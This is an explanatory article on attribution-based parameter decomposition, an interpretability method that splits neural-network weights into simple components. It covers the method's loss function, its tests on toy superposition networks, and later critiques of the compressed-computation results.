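# Attribution-based parameter decomposition and its practical failure points

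## Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained neural networks have learned. It splits a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into a sum of pieces, aiming for each piece to be simple and for only a few to matter for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, introduced APD and demonstrated it on small networks for which the researchers knew in advance what a correct split should look like. Two successors have since replaced much of the original procedure. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the first, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the second, an adversarial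 version, to a small language model.

### Weights, rank and ablation

Most of a network's weights are entries in matrices. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers (its input activations) by a weight matrix, then applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The architecture groups the weights into matrices, but a researcher can ignore this grouping and put all the entries in one long list, the parameter vector. For example, two 2×2 matrices make a vector of eight numbers, which is a point in an eight-dimensional "parameter space". A single vector in this space can have nonzero entries in several layers.

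The rank of a matrix measures how many independent things it does to its input. A rank-one matrix does one, and it is always the product of a column and a row (an outer product):

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Given the input $(x, y)$, this matrix computes one number, $3x + y$, and outputs that number times $(1, 2)$, so every output lies on the same line. The identity matrix, which leaves both inputs as they are, has rank two, so building it takes two rank-one pieces, and many different pairs would work.

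$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both answers are correct, and the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them requires another criterion, which APD bases on what the network does on actual inputs.

The basic test is ablation, which means removing a piece, wholly or partly, and observing how the output changes. In a podcast interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey used the example of a car's brakes. Removing them has no effect on how the car moves unless the driver is braking, when it changes the outcome greatly. Because a piece can be idle on one input and essential on another, the test has to be run on each input separately.

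Testing every combination of pieces is infeasible, because the number of combinations doubles with each added piece (twenty pieces already give more than a million). APD therefore uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a weight. It multiplies the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the weight changes slightly, by the distance from the weight's current value to zero. The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the weight, but it can be badly off otherwise.

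### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition is the reason that the obvious ways of cutting up a weight matrix fail. A network is in superposition when it stores or computes more features than a layer has dimensions or neurons, a feature being, roughly, some property of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in a model small enough to draw, and Braun and colleagues used the same model as their first test. It squeezes its input $x$ through a narrow layer and tries to rebuild it on the other side:

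$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

In the smallest version, $x$ has five entries, each representing a feature that is usually zero, and the narrow layer has two dimensions. The matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, and each column is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that the arrows in this model can all be perpendicular as long as the represented features do not outnumber the dimensions. Beyond that, they have to overlap. Five arrows in a plane overlap a good deal, and training often arranges them as a regular pentagon.

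The overlap is tolerable if features rarely occur together, which is why superposition goes with sparse inputs. If the arrows have length one and only the first feature is on, at strength 1, then before the ReLU and the bias $b$ the first output is 1, its two neighbours in the pentagon are about 0.31, and the two features on the far side are about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours, so only the correct output stays above zero. It drops to 0.69, but slightly longer arrows make up the loss. If the first and third features are on together, the same bias leaves only the second feature's output above zero, even though that feature is off.

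What are the mechanisms of this network, the parts of its computation that a good split should separate? Braun and colleagues propose five matrices, one per feature:

$$Z^{(c)}=W_{:,c}\,e_c^\top$$

The matrix $Z^{(c)}$ keeps column $c$ of $W$ and sets every other column to zero. The five matrices add up to $W$, and each has rank one. When only feature $c$ is active, replacing $W$ with $Z^{(c)}$ causes almost no change in the output, because the other columns contribute only faint interference that the ReLU threshold suppresses. These are the "ground-truth" mechanisms used to check APD on this model.

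Singular value decomposition, the standard tool for breaking a matrix into rank-one pieces, cannot find the five mechanisms because it returns at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, which is two here. For a regular pentagon, the two pieces are equally large, so their directions are arbitrary, and any direction in the plane overlaps with at least four of the five features. Non-negative matrix factorisation has the same limit on the number of pieces.

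That limit does not apply in parameter space. $W$ has ten entries, so its parameter space has ten dimensions. The five matrices $Z^{(c)}$ are mutually orthogonal there because no two share a nonzero entry, even though the features they handle cannot all be orthogonal in the plane of activations.

### Why the authors turned from activations to weights

Most work on superposition decomposes the activations instead. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Only a few latents are active at a time. The dictionary can hold far more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it could in principle include all five arrows of the pentagon. Sharkey did some of the early work on sparse autoencoders, and the objections below are the reasons he and his co-authors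 gave for moving on from them. The papers that raise these objections share several authors with the APD paper, so they explain the researchers' motives more than they provide independent confirmation.

One problem with dictionary methods is reconstruction error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on GPT-4 in which a dictionary of 16 million latents replaced the real activations. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation, so the dictionary evidently missed parts of the activations that matter a lot for prediction.

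Sparse dictionaries also show feature splitting. In a larger dictionary, for example, a latent for cats is replaced by latents for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons, so the list of units depends on the size the researcher picked. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) found that latents often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller autoencoder. The paper allows that autoencoders may remain useful at a size that suits the task, and Sharkey and colleagues note a dispute over whether splitting is a problem. Splitting may be partly curable. *C²R* (2026) attributes it to training objectives that score each sample separately, and reports much less splitting after adding a penalty for inconsistency across samples.

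The third complaint is that a dictionary of latents doesn't explain their geometry. The latent for Einstein points in a similar direction to latents for physics, German things and famous people, but a dictionary lists them as separate units. Braun and colleagues conjecture that the Einstein direction is similar to the physics directions because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to activations that point that way. If so, the explanation is in the weights.

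*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) makes a more general argument, using the example of a layer that represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Even if later layers use colour and shape separately, a sparse autoencoder with four latents will learn one latent per object, because that requires only one active latent per input, while separate colour and shape latents would require two. The layer's activations are the same whether later layers use whole objects or separate colours and shapes. Only the later computation, which the weights carry out, shows which description fits the network.

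Readers of the essay objected that knowing a model represents red squares is worth having even if the model internally handles red and square separately, and the reply acknowledged that there was no decisive argument against this. It seems fair to leave that question open. The example shows that one layer's activations can be insufficient to determine how the model handles red and square, but it doesn't show that decomposing the weights will reveal this.

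### Parameter components and the three aims

Braun and colleagues take a trained network, the target network, with parameter vector $\theta^*$, and look for parameter components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ that each capture one mechanism. Each component is a vector with one entry, often zero, for every weight in the network.

"Interpretability in Parameter Space" gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may involve many neurons across several layers, but the paper argues that a single vector in parameter space holds the fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the fact matters, while subtracting the vector entirely leaves the output unchanged on inputs about something else.

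Since countless sets of vectors add up to $\theta^*$, the authors set three aims for a good one:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to the weights of the target network.
- Minimality: as few components as possible suffice to reproduce the network's output on any given input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible, which the authors measure by adding up the ranks of its matrices over all layers.

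Faithfulness in this sense requires more than matching behaviour, because two networks with different weights can behave identically. The APD paper also uses it to address feature splitting. If a layer applies the same linear map to every input, a dictionary method can keep improving its sparsity score by adding finer latents for ever narrower classes of input. APD's components must sum to the actual weights, so the method can't add extra components as freely. According to the APD paper, the best decomposition should therefore be a single component that performs the map. This is a reasonable argument, but it rests on a thought experiment.

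Each aim is of little use without the others. A single component equal to $\theta^*$ is perfectly faithful, and it is minimal because one component always suffices, but it is no simpler than the network and explains nothing. A neuron-by-neuron account is accurate but needlessly long, and its units respond to several unrelated things. APD balances the aims using the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description of the data. It applies the principle to the set of components active on each input, with the description length averaged over the training data. The aims then become terms in the training loss.

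A simple component can have a rank higher than one. Some networks represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions, so a mechanism that operates on the circle would naturally have rank two. Two rank-one pieces that always act together can be described more briefly as one component.

Filan asked whether the same reasoning would make APD fuse a car's steering wheel and speedometer into one mechanism, since both are in action whenever the car is running. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. He agreed with Filan that the inputs must include cases that distinguish the parts, so a decomposition is always relative to a set of data.

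### The assumption that mechanisms add up

All of this presupposes that mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity, and it has two parts. The components must sum to the target weights, $\theta^*=\sum_c P_c$. And on each input $x$ the inactive components must be removable to any degree and in any combination:

$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_c \gamma_c P_c\Big)\approx f(x\,|\,\theta^*)$$

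Here $f$ is the network's output, and $\gamma_c$ is 1 for each active component and can be any value from 0 to 1 for each of the others.

Deleting all the inactive components at once is too weak a test, as the paper shows with a counterexample. Its components are the weights of specialist networks, each good at one of the target network's tasks and otherwise unrelated to it, plus a last component equal to whatever remainder brings the total to $\theta^*$. On every input, one specialist alone gives the correct answer, yet the components reveal nothing about how the target network works. Partial ablation catches this, because there is no reason for the output to be correct when half of the remainder is added to the right specialist.

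The assumption held approximately in the small networks that Braun and colleagues studied. Existing theoretical constructions for computing more functions than a network has neurons also satisfy it, up to a small amount of noise, which gives some reason to expect it to hold in real models that compute in superposition. Braun and colleagues call it an empirical question whether the assumption holds in the larger networks that people want to understand.

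Sharkey told Filan that he had not decided whether a network has a true decomposition into mechanisms, or whether the shortest description is just the explanation people ought to prefer. Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Their experiment comes closest to testing that assumption at language-model scale. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, they trained rank-one pieces to preserve the model's behaviour under ablations chosen to break it. Their success supports the assumption for one small model.

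## The loss function and one training step

APD's loss function is based on description length, measured in bits. Under the minimum description length principle, as stated in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), the best model minimizes its own length plus the length of the data given the model. Braun and colleagues use a narrower measure, the number of bits needed to report which components influenced the output for a given input and how strongly. They look for the decomposition that minimizes this number on average across inputs.

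### Counting the bits

Each component has an attribution on each input, a score for its influence on the output. Suppose there are $C$ components, each a single rank-one matrix for now, and that writing down one score takes $\alpha$ bits. The simplest way to report the scores is to list them all in a fixed order, which takes $C\alpha$ bits per input. For 100 components at 8 bits each, that is 800 bits, even if nearly all the scores are zero.

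A sparse report lists only the nonzero scores, each with the index of its component. An index for one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, or 6.64 bits for 100 components, so each active component takes $8 + 6.64 \approx 14.6$ bits. The sparse report is shorter than a list of all 100 scores when no more than 54 components are active.

Two active rank-one pieces take about 29.3 bits to describe as separate components. If they are always active together, a single index can stand for both, and the total falls to $6.64 + 16 \approx 22.6$ bits. But when only one piece is active, the merged component's description still includes two scores, which wastes 8 bits. With these numbers, merging saves bits on average if both pieces are active on more than about 55% of the inputs that use either. In general, the threshold is $\alpha/(\alpha+\log_2 C)$.

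Allowing components of any rank, in any number of layers, gives the ideal objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MDL}}(x)=\log_2(C)\sum_{c}\|A_c(x)\|_0+\alpha\sum_{c}\|A_c(x)\|_0\sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})$$

Here $A_c(x)$ is the attribution of component $c$, and $\|A_c(x)\|_0$ is 1 if that attribution is nonzero and 0 otherwise. The first sum counts the active components, which measures minimality. The second adds up their ranks over all layers $l$, which measures simplicity.

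Although $\alpha$ began as the precision of a score, in this formula it sets the resolution of the whole decomposition. At $\alpha = 0$ extra ranks are free, so every merger pays and the result is one component equal to the target network's weights. As $\alpha$ grows, the threshold for merging climbs towards 100%, and Braun and colleagues note that in the limit all components have rank one. (By the same arithmetic, a pair that never acts apart is an exception, because merging it saves an index at any finite $\alpha$.)

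In the podcast interview, Filan asked whether a lazy decomposition with one component per layer would score well. Sharkey answered that it would only if every input used everything in every layer. He described a three-layer network in which half of each layer serves one kind of input and half serves the other. If each layer has rank 10 and $\alpha$ is again 8, the formula gives these costs per input:

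| Decomposition | Active components | Total active rank | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network as one component | 1 of 1 | 30 | 240.0 |
| One component per layer | 3 of 3 | 30 | 244.8 |
| One component per half-layer | 3 of 6 | 15 | 127.8 |
| One component per half, across all layers | 1 of 2 | 15 | 121.0 |
| Rank-one pieces | 15 of 30 | 15 | 193.6 |

Splitting by layer is slightly worse than not splitting at all. The decomposition with the lowest loss follows the division in the data and crosses the layer boundaries.

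If two rank-one pieces of the same matrix share a direction, their sum can also have rank one. The objective then doesn't penalize merging them, even if they handle unrelated inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their later decompositions, where one piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

The number of available components hardly affects the description length, because $C$ appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 100 to 200 components adds one bit per active component. Filan gave an example in which one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, though three shared components would have served both. Each input has three active components either way, so he could not see what would push the method towards sharing. Sharkey agreed that the total number of components should also be small. Their explanation was that if both inputs use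 the same weights in the target network, training pulls both sets of components towards those weights, and they merge. This requires the target network to have a shared mechanism already. Faithfulness also discourages duplicates, since two full copies of a mechanism would add up to twice the target's weights.

Filan had also expected description length to settle the method's free choices, as it can settle the degree of a polynomial in regression. Sharkey said it cannot do so fully, because someone must first decide how much output error and complexity to tolerate before asking how few components suffice. He expected a curve of best trade-offs and was not sure that a single best setting exists. Bushnaq and colleagues still had to choose an $\alpha$ in 2026, but they had moved it into an optional step that groups small pieces after training.

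### A loss that gradient descent can lower

Gradient descent cannot minimise the ideal objective because the number of active components and their rank are both step functions. Attributions of 0.001 and 100 both count as fully active. Reducing either one slightly leaves the count unchanged, so the slope is zero and gives the optimiser no direction. Rank behaves the same way. As Filan pointed out, any noise gives a matrix full rank, and shrinking the noise does not lower the rank until the noise is exactly zero.

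The objective also lacks any tie to the target network. If all the components are zero, no component is active and the report is empty. Braun and colleagues therefore add a faithfulness term and replace the two step functions with smooth substitutes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}}(x)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{simp}}(x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}=\Big\lVert\,\theta^*-\sum_c P_c\,\Big\rVert^2$$

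$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}}(x)=D\Big(f(x|\theta^*),\,f(x|\kappa(x))\Big),\qquad \kappa(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)\,P_c$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simp}}(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The faithfulness term is the sum of squared differences between the target weights and the summed components, taken over every weight in the network, and it does not depend on the input. In the other two terms, $s_c(x)$ is 1 if APD has selected component $c$ for the input $x$ and 0 otherwise, so $\kappa(x)$ is the weight vector made of only the selected components. $D$ measures the distance between two outputs, for example their mean squared difference. The $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. Raising them to a power $p$ of at most 1 makes their sum a workable proxy for rank.

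The ideal objective minimizes the number of active components. In the practical loss, the researcher instead fixes that number in advance by choosing $k$, the average number of components that APD selects per input. The minimality term then measures how badly the selected components reproduce the target's output. A low value means that $k$ components are enough, but the term does not reward needing fewer.

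The constants also no longer have their original meanings. $\beta$ now includes the $\log_2 C$, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the researcher tunes. Apollo Research's short online summary, *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, accordingly describes the losses as minimising a proxy for description length. Sharkey told Filan that the team was not attached to the gradient scores or to this measure of simplicity. He considered it fundamental to break the parameters into directions that add up to the original parameters.

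Braun and colleagues also devised a version that doesn't fix the number of active components. It penalises the attributions directly:

$$\mathcal{L}^{L_p}_{\text{min}}(x)=\sum_c |A_c(x)|^{p_1},\qquad p_1\le 1$$

These small powers push many attributions close to zero while leaving a few large, and unlike a count, they have a usable slope. The simplicity term in this version weights each component's singular values by the same power of its attribution, so a component that matters little on an input adds little to the penalty for that input. Early sparse autoencoders used similar penalties on their latents, and later ones switched to selecting the top $k$. In early trials, the $L_p$ version of APD worked less well than the top-$k$ version "for unknown reasons", and the team did not explore it thoroughly. It is hard to conclude much from these results because the problem could have been the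 penalty, the gradient scores it acts on, or untuned settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* later used a penalty of the same form successfully, but applied it to learned importance values instead of gradient scores.

### One step, in order

Training starts from random components, so their sum is initially unrelated to the target network. The figures below come from the team's run of APD, starting with 50 components, on a toy model of superposition with 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions.

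1. APD runs the target network, with its original weights, on a batch of 2,048 inputs and keeps the outputs.
2. It works backwards from each output entry to find how sensitive that entry is to every weight. With 40 outputs this takes 40 backward passes. APD combines the sensitivities with the components to give each component a score on each input, 102,400 scores in all.
3. It selects the highest scores in the whole batch. With $k = 1$ it selects 2,048 of them, an average of one component per input.
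4. For each input, it adds up the selected components and runs the network again with only those weights. This is the sparse forward pass.
5. It computes the three losses. Faithfulness compares the sum of all the components with the target weights, minimality compares the outputs of the two forward passes, and simplicity penalises the selected components.
6. It takes the gradient of the total loss, and an optimiser adjusts the components slightly. The target network stays as it was.

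The run repeated these steps 20,000 times. APD uses the scores in step 2 only to choose components. The loss does not include them, so training raises a component's score only indirectly, by making that component contribute more to the output on the inputs for which APD selected it.

Sharkey explained to Filan how this separates mechanisms. Suppose that early in training two components each carry part of the weights for feature one. On an input with only that feature, one of them will almost certainly score slightly higher, and if APD can select only one component, it selects that one. The sparse pass then falls short of the target's output, and the minimality loss pushes the selected component to supply what is missing. Its score on such inputs rises, so APD selects it again the next time. The two components now add up to more than the target weights, so the faithfulness loss pushes both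 of them down. The minimality loss counteracts this for the selected component, so the other one shrinks.

A component that APD does not select for any input in the batch receives no gradient from the minimality or simplicity losses. Only the faithfulness loss updates it, pulling it towards whatever part of the target network's parameters the other components leave out.

In the interview, Sharkey summarised the step as two forward and two backward passes, with the first forward pass run on the sum of the components. In the paper, this pass uses the target network. The two versions nearly agree once the components sum closely to the target network's parameters, but they can differ a lot early in training. On the smallest toy model, with five features in two dimensions, Braun and colleagues had to compute the attribution scores from the summed components to get their results, but this change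 did not help elsewhere.

APD does not decompose the network's biases. It treats them as one extra component that is active on every input. Strictly, the ground-truth mechanism for feature $c$ in the superposition model also includes the $c$-th entry of the bias, which the decomposition does not assign to it. A bias could in principle be decomposed too, because it can be rewritten as one more column of a weight matrix, but the team left this for later work.

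### The condition that training never checks

The sparse forward pass tests only whether the output is preserved when all unselected components are removed at once. The assumption of parameter linearity requires the output to be preserved under every other combination of removals too, including partial ones. With 100 components and one of them active, the sparse pass checks a single setting of the other 99. There are about $6\times10^{29}$ ways to switch those 99 fully on or off, not counting partial removals.

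The stricter test matters when components cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues consider two components that push the output in opposite directions, so removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. Both can pass as inactive under the weaker test, but both count as important under the stricter one.

The strict test also rules out the earlier decomposition into unrelated specialist networks, or experts, whose last component is the remainder:

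$$P_C=\theta^*-\sum_{c=1}^{C-1}P_c$$

A network with two weights can illustrate the trick. It multiplies its input $x$ by 2 and then by 3, so its weights are $(2, 3)$ and its output is $6x$. Any two weights whose product is 6 give the same output, so many "experts" can reproduce the target's output with the wrong weights. The table shows two of them, each with the remainder it requires. The last row gives the size of APD's score. For a network with one output, the score is calculated by multiplying each of the component's weights by the gradient of the target network's output with respect to that weight, then adding the products.

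| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | $(-2, -3)$ | $(6, 1)$ |
| Remainder | $(4, 6)$ | $(-4, 2)$ |
| Output of the expert alone | $6x$ | $6x$ |
| Output with the whole remainder added | $6x$ | $6x$ |
| Output with half the remainder added | $0$ | $8x$ |
| Scores at $x=1$: expert, remainder | 12, 24 | 20, 8 |

Both splits are perfectly faithful, and in both the expert alone gives the correct output. Adding half the remainder exposes them both.

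APD never runs that test during training. It uses the scores as a proxy, which assumes that a component with a low score can be removed. The proxy works in split A, where the remainder has the higher score. With $k=1$, APD runs the sparse pass on $(4, 6)$ alone, gets $24x$, and incurs a large minimality loss. The proxy fails in split B, where APD selects the expert, the sparse pass returns exactly $6x$, and the faithfulness and minimality losses are both zero. The simplicity term penalizes split B somewhat, because it grows with the size of the weights and $(6, 1)$ is larger in that sense than $(2, 3)$, but it adds nothing for the remainder because it applies only to selected components.

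Braun and colleagues recognized that matching outputs might be too weak a constraint, particularly with imperfect scores, so they sometimes add a loss term that compares some of the hidden activations in the sparse pass with those in the target network. In the two-weight example, this term would penalize split B, because after the first weight the target's activation is $2x$ and the expert's is $6x$. The term can also make deeper networks easier to train, since APD can match the target layer by layer instead of relearning everything from the output.

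Matching every hidden activation would be a mistake, though. Theories of computation in superposition predict that unused components still add some noise to the values entering a nonlinearity, which then filters it out. To match those values, the sparse pass would have to reproduce noise from components it should leave out. For their two models that compute more functions than they have neurons, Braun and colleagues matched the activations after the nonlinearity. They regard the right balance as an open problem.

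They tested the strict condition on those same models after training, by removing random halves of the components while keeping the ones that the input needed. For most components, the output barely changed. This is useful evidence about the finished decompositions, but the test covered random combinations, not partial removals, and it did not affect what APD learned. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* added the condition to training by removing unimportant pieces by random amounts at every step. This was a precursor of the adversarial ablations that Bushnaq and colleagues used.

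## What the method recovered on small test networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD mainly on three kinds of small network. The first, a superposition model, stores more features than it has dimensions. The second appears to compute more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads that same computation over two layers. The researchers knew what they expected a single component to do in each network, but they had exact matrices to compare the components with only for the superposition model.

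### Features in superposition

In the toy model of superposition, each ground-truth mechanism is the weight matrix $W$ with all but one column set to zero. The small version had 5 features and 2 hidden dimensions, and the larger one had 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions. Each feature was on with probability 0.05, at a random strength between 0 and 1.

To score a decomposition, they compared each column of $W$ with the same column of every component and kept the best match. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two perpendicular ones. Averaging the best matches over all $m$ features gives the "mean max cosine similarity":

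$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_c\;\frac{P_{c,:,j}\cdot W_{:,j}}{\lVert P_{c,:,j}\rVert\,\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert}$$

Here $P_{c,:,j}$ is column $j$ of component $c$. Because cosine similarity ignores length, a second measure divides the length of each best-matching column by the length of the target's column and averages the ratios.

The cosine was 0.998 for the small model and 0.996 for the larger one, or angles of about 4 and 5 degrees. The learned columns were somewhat too short in both. The larger model's result is more impressive, because good matches are easier to find by chance in two dimensions than in ten. Five random vectors in two dimensions would average about 0.79, while 50 in ten dimensions would average only about 0.67.

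Neither measure can detect a failure to separate the features. A single component equal to $W$ would score a perfect 1 on both, since all its columns match. The evidence for separation comes from the researchers' plots of the individual components, which show that each one in the small model handles one feature. The cosine shows that it does so in almost the right direction.

The small model was also brittle, and APD succeeded on it only with scores computed from the summed components. The researchers suspect interference between the overlapping features caused this. In the larger model, the components outnumbered the features by ten, which left room for dead components (those that no training input activates any longer).

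The nonzero column of each component is also the direction that represents its feature in the hidden layer. The larger decomposition therefore yields 40 directions in a ten-dimensional space, the kind of list a sparse autoencoder is trained to learn from activations. The model computes its output with the transpose of $W$, so the same component also reads its feature back from that direction.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

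Storing features is only part of what networks do with them. For the second test, Braun and colleagues trained a network to compute a function of each of 100 features:

$$y_i = x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

Each feature was on with probability 0.01, at a random value between −1 and 1. The network had only 50 neurons. It also had a residual stream, a vector that carries information past the neurons and to which the neurons add their results. The stream was 1,000 numbers wide. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ gave each feature its own direction in the stream, with length one, and the transpose of that matrix, $W_U$, read the outputs. The whole network is:

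$$\hat{y}=W_UW_E\,x+W_UW_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}W_E\,x)$$

The first term bypasses the neurons and gives approximately $x$, so the neurons have to compute the ReLU part. APD decomposed only the neurons' weights, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$.

The researchers used as a baseline a naive solution in which each of the 50 neurons computes one function perfectly and the other 50 functions are ignored. Their trained network beat this baseline only with a wide residual stream, so they chose a width of 1,000. The network treated all 100 features about equally and computed none of them exactly. When only feature 42 was active, at strength 1, the output was about 1.6 instead of 2. The bypass supplies 1 of that, so the neurons added only about 0.6. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the squared-error loss, because scaling up the neurons' output would correct feature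 42 but raise the overall loss.

There was no list of ground-truth matrices for this network. Instead, the researchers measured how much each neuron contributes to each feature, by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads the feature by how strongly it writes to the matching output:

$$\big(W_{U[i,:]}W_{\text{out}}\big)\odot\big(W_{\text{in}}W_{E[:,i]}\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the result is a list of 50 numbers for feature $i$. For example, a neuron that reads the feature with weight 0.5 and writes to the feature's output with weight 0.4 contributes 0.2. If only feature $i$ is on, at strength 1, the contributions of the neurons that read it with positive weight add up to exactly the layer's output for that feature.

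The same formula works for a single component if one substitutes its share of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. The researchers started with 130 components because some always died, and compared the main component for each feature with the target network. Each of the 100 features had a component that used the same neurons as the target network, even though those neurons also served other features.

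This evidence is less precise than the cosines because it comes from comparing bar charts by eye. A perfect match would not be desirable, because the target's contributions include interference from other features that share the neurons, and a component for one feature should leave that interference out.

### Removing half of the components

Ablating random halves of the components (50 at a time) provides better evidence that they had specialised. In the "scrubbed" runs, the researchers always kept the components for the features that were on, and in the "anti-scrubbed" runs they always removed them. The names come from an earlier testing method called causal scrubbing.

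They first ran this test 10,000 times with only feature 42 on. Removing other components changed the output only slightly as long as the component for feature 42 stayed in. They then repeated the test on inputs from the training distribution and measured the squared difference from the target network's output. Removing unrelated components did not increase this loss much, but removing the relevant ones did.

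The histogram of losses had two humps in both conditions, which the researchers traced to components that partly handle a second feature. Suppose that component A handles most of feature 7, while component B mainly handles feature 20 but also a small part of feature 7. When feature 7 is on, the scrubbed runs always keep A, but about half of them remove B. The loss is low when B is kept and higher when it is removed. The anti-scrubbed runs always remove A, and their loss is lower when B is kept, so two humps appear again.

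Removing some components did harm even when their main feature was off, because another feature also depended on them. In preliminary work, the researchers found signs that better settings, a different loss or a restriction to rank-one components would reduce the problem.

### The same task in two layers

For the third test, the researchers split the 50 neurons into two layers of 25 and left the rest of the task unchanged. They started APD with 200 components, so that 100 could end up unused.

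The surviving components used neurons in both layers and again matched the target network's contributions feature by feature. The ablation test gave similar results. However, the decomposition was less clean, as more components carried two features than in the one-layer network.

This result most clearly distinguishes APD from methods that work on one layer at a time. Those methods would return separate pieces for the two layers, and someone would then have to work out which pieces belong together, a step APD did not need.

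The task is a mild test of this ability, though. Computing a ReLU takes a single nonlinear step, so the second layer can contribute without using the first layer's results. A mechanism whose second step depends on the result of its first would be a harder test. APD gave only a rough decomposition of a hand-coded network whose functions were also spread over two layers.

### Does the network really compute 100 functions?

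The two experiments with ReLU functions matter most if the target network computes more functions than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues were not sure that it did, because computation in superposition relies on sparse inputs and they suspected that their network depended on sparsity less than it should. Their experiments to check this were inconclusive, so they introduced the more cautious term "compressed computation".

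Their caution was justified. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, first posted in June 2025, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the network's advantage to an unintended feature of its design. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author, had also been a core contributor to the APD paper.

The accident lies in the bypass. Random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but their overlaps are still typically about 0.03. The bypass therefore adds a little of every active input to every output. If $W_UW_E=I-M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, then $M$ describes this mixing. Subtracting the bypass from the desired output $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ leaves what the neurons actually have to produce:

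$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$$

Bhagat and colleagues could therefore drop the bypass, put $M$ directly into the training labels, and then change or remove the mixing. They compared the results with the naive solution. A feature that the network ignores adds an average squared error of about 0.167 when it is on, so ignoring half of the features gives an average error of 0.083 per feature.

With mixing, the trained network reached about 0.06. Without it, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs. Replacing the original $M$ with a random matrix also produced an advantage, which grew with the size of the matrix's entries up to about 0.03 and then declined.

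The original interpretation could still hold if mixing only helped training find a solution that then computes all 100 functions without mixing. The researchers tested this by training a network with mixing and then continuing without it. The loss immediately returned to the naive level, whereas it should have stayed below that level if the network had learned to compute all 100 functions.

The weights also fit this account. The directions that the neurons read from and write to lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by $M$. The researchers constructed weights from $M$ alone that beat the naive baseline over a range of mixing strengths. These weights performed worse than the trained ones, so part of the network's solution remains unexplained.

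The critique by Bhagat and colleagues undermines the claim that APD has separated computation in superposition. They re-examined the target network, not APD's components, so they did not show that APD decomposed the network wrongly. The ablation results still show that APD can separate how neurons that serve several features handle different inputs. The critique does not affect the results on the toy model of superposition, since that model has no such bypass.

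The critique makes the correct decomposition of this network less certain. Braun and colleagues looked for one component per feature because they assumed the network computes one function per feature. If its weights are organised largely around 50 directions of the mixing matrix, a different set of components might describe it better. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* separately rejected APD's interpretation of the output matrix. The two-layer network has the same kind of bypass and probably the same problem, although the critique did not analyse it.

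### A repaired test network

A year later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found a version of the task that does seem to produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, they removed the bypass and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square.

Suppose a network can either get one feature exactly right and another wrong by 1, or get both wrong by 0.7. The first option gives a loss of 1 whether errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. The second gives a loss of 0.98 with squares but only 0.48 with fourth powers. The higher power therefore favours a network that handles every feature moderately well.

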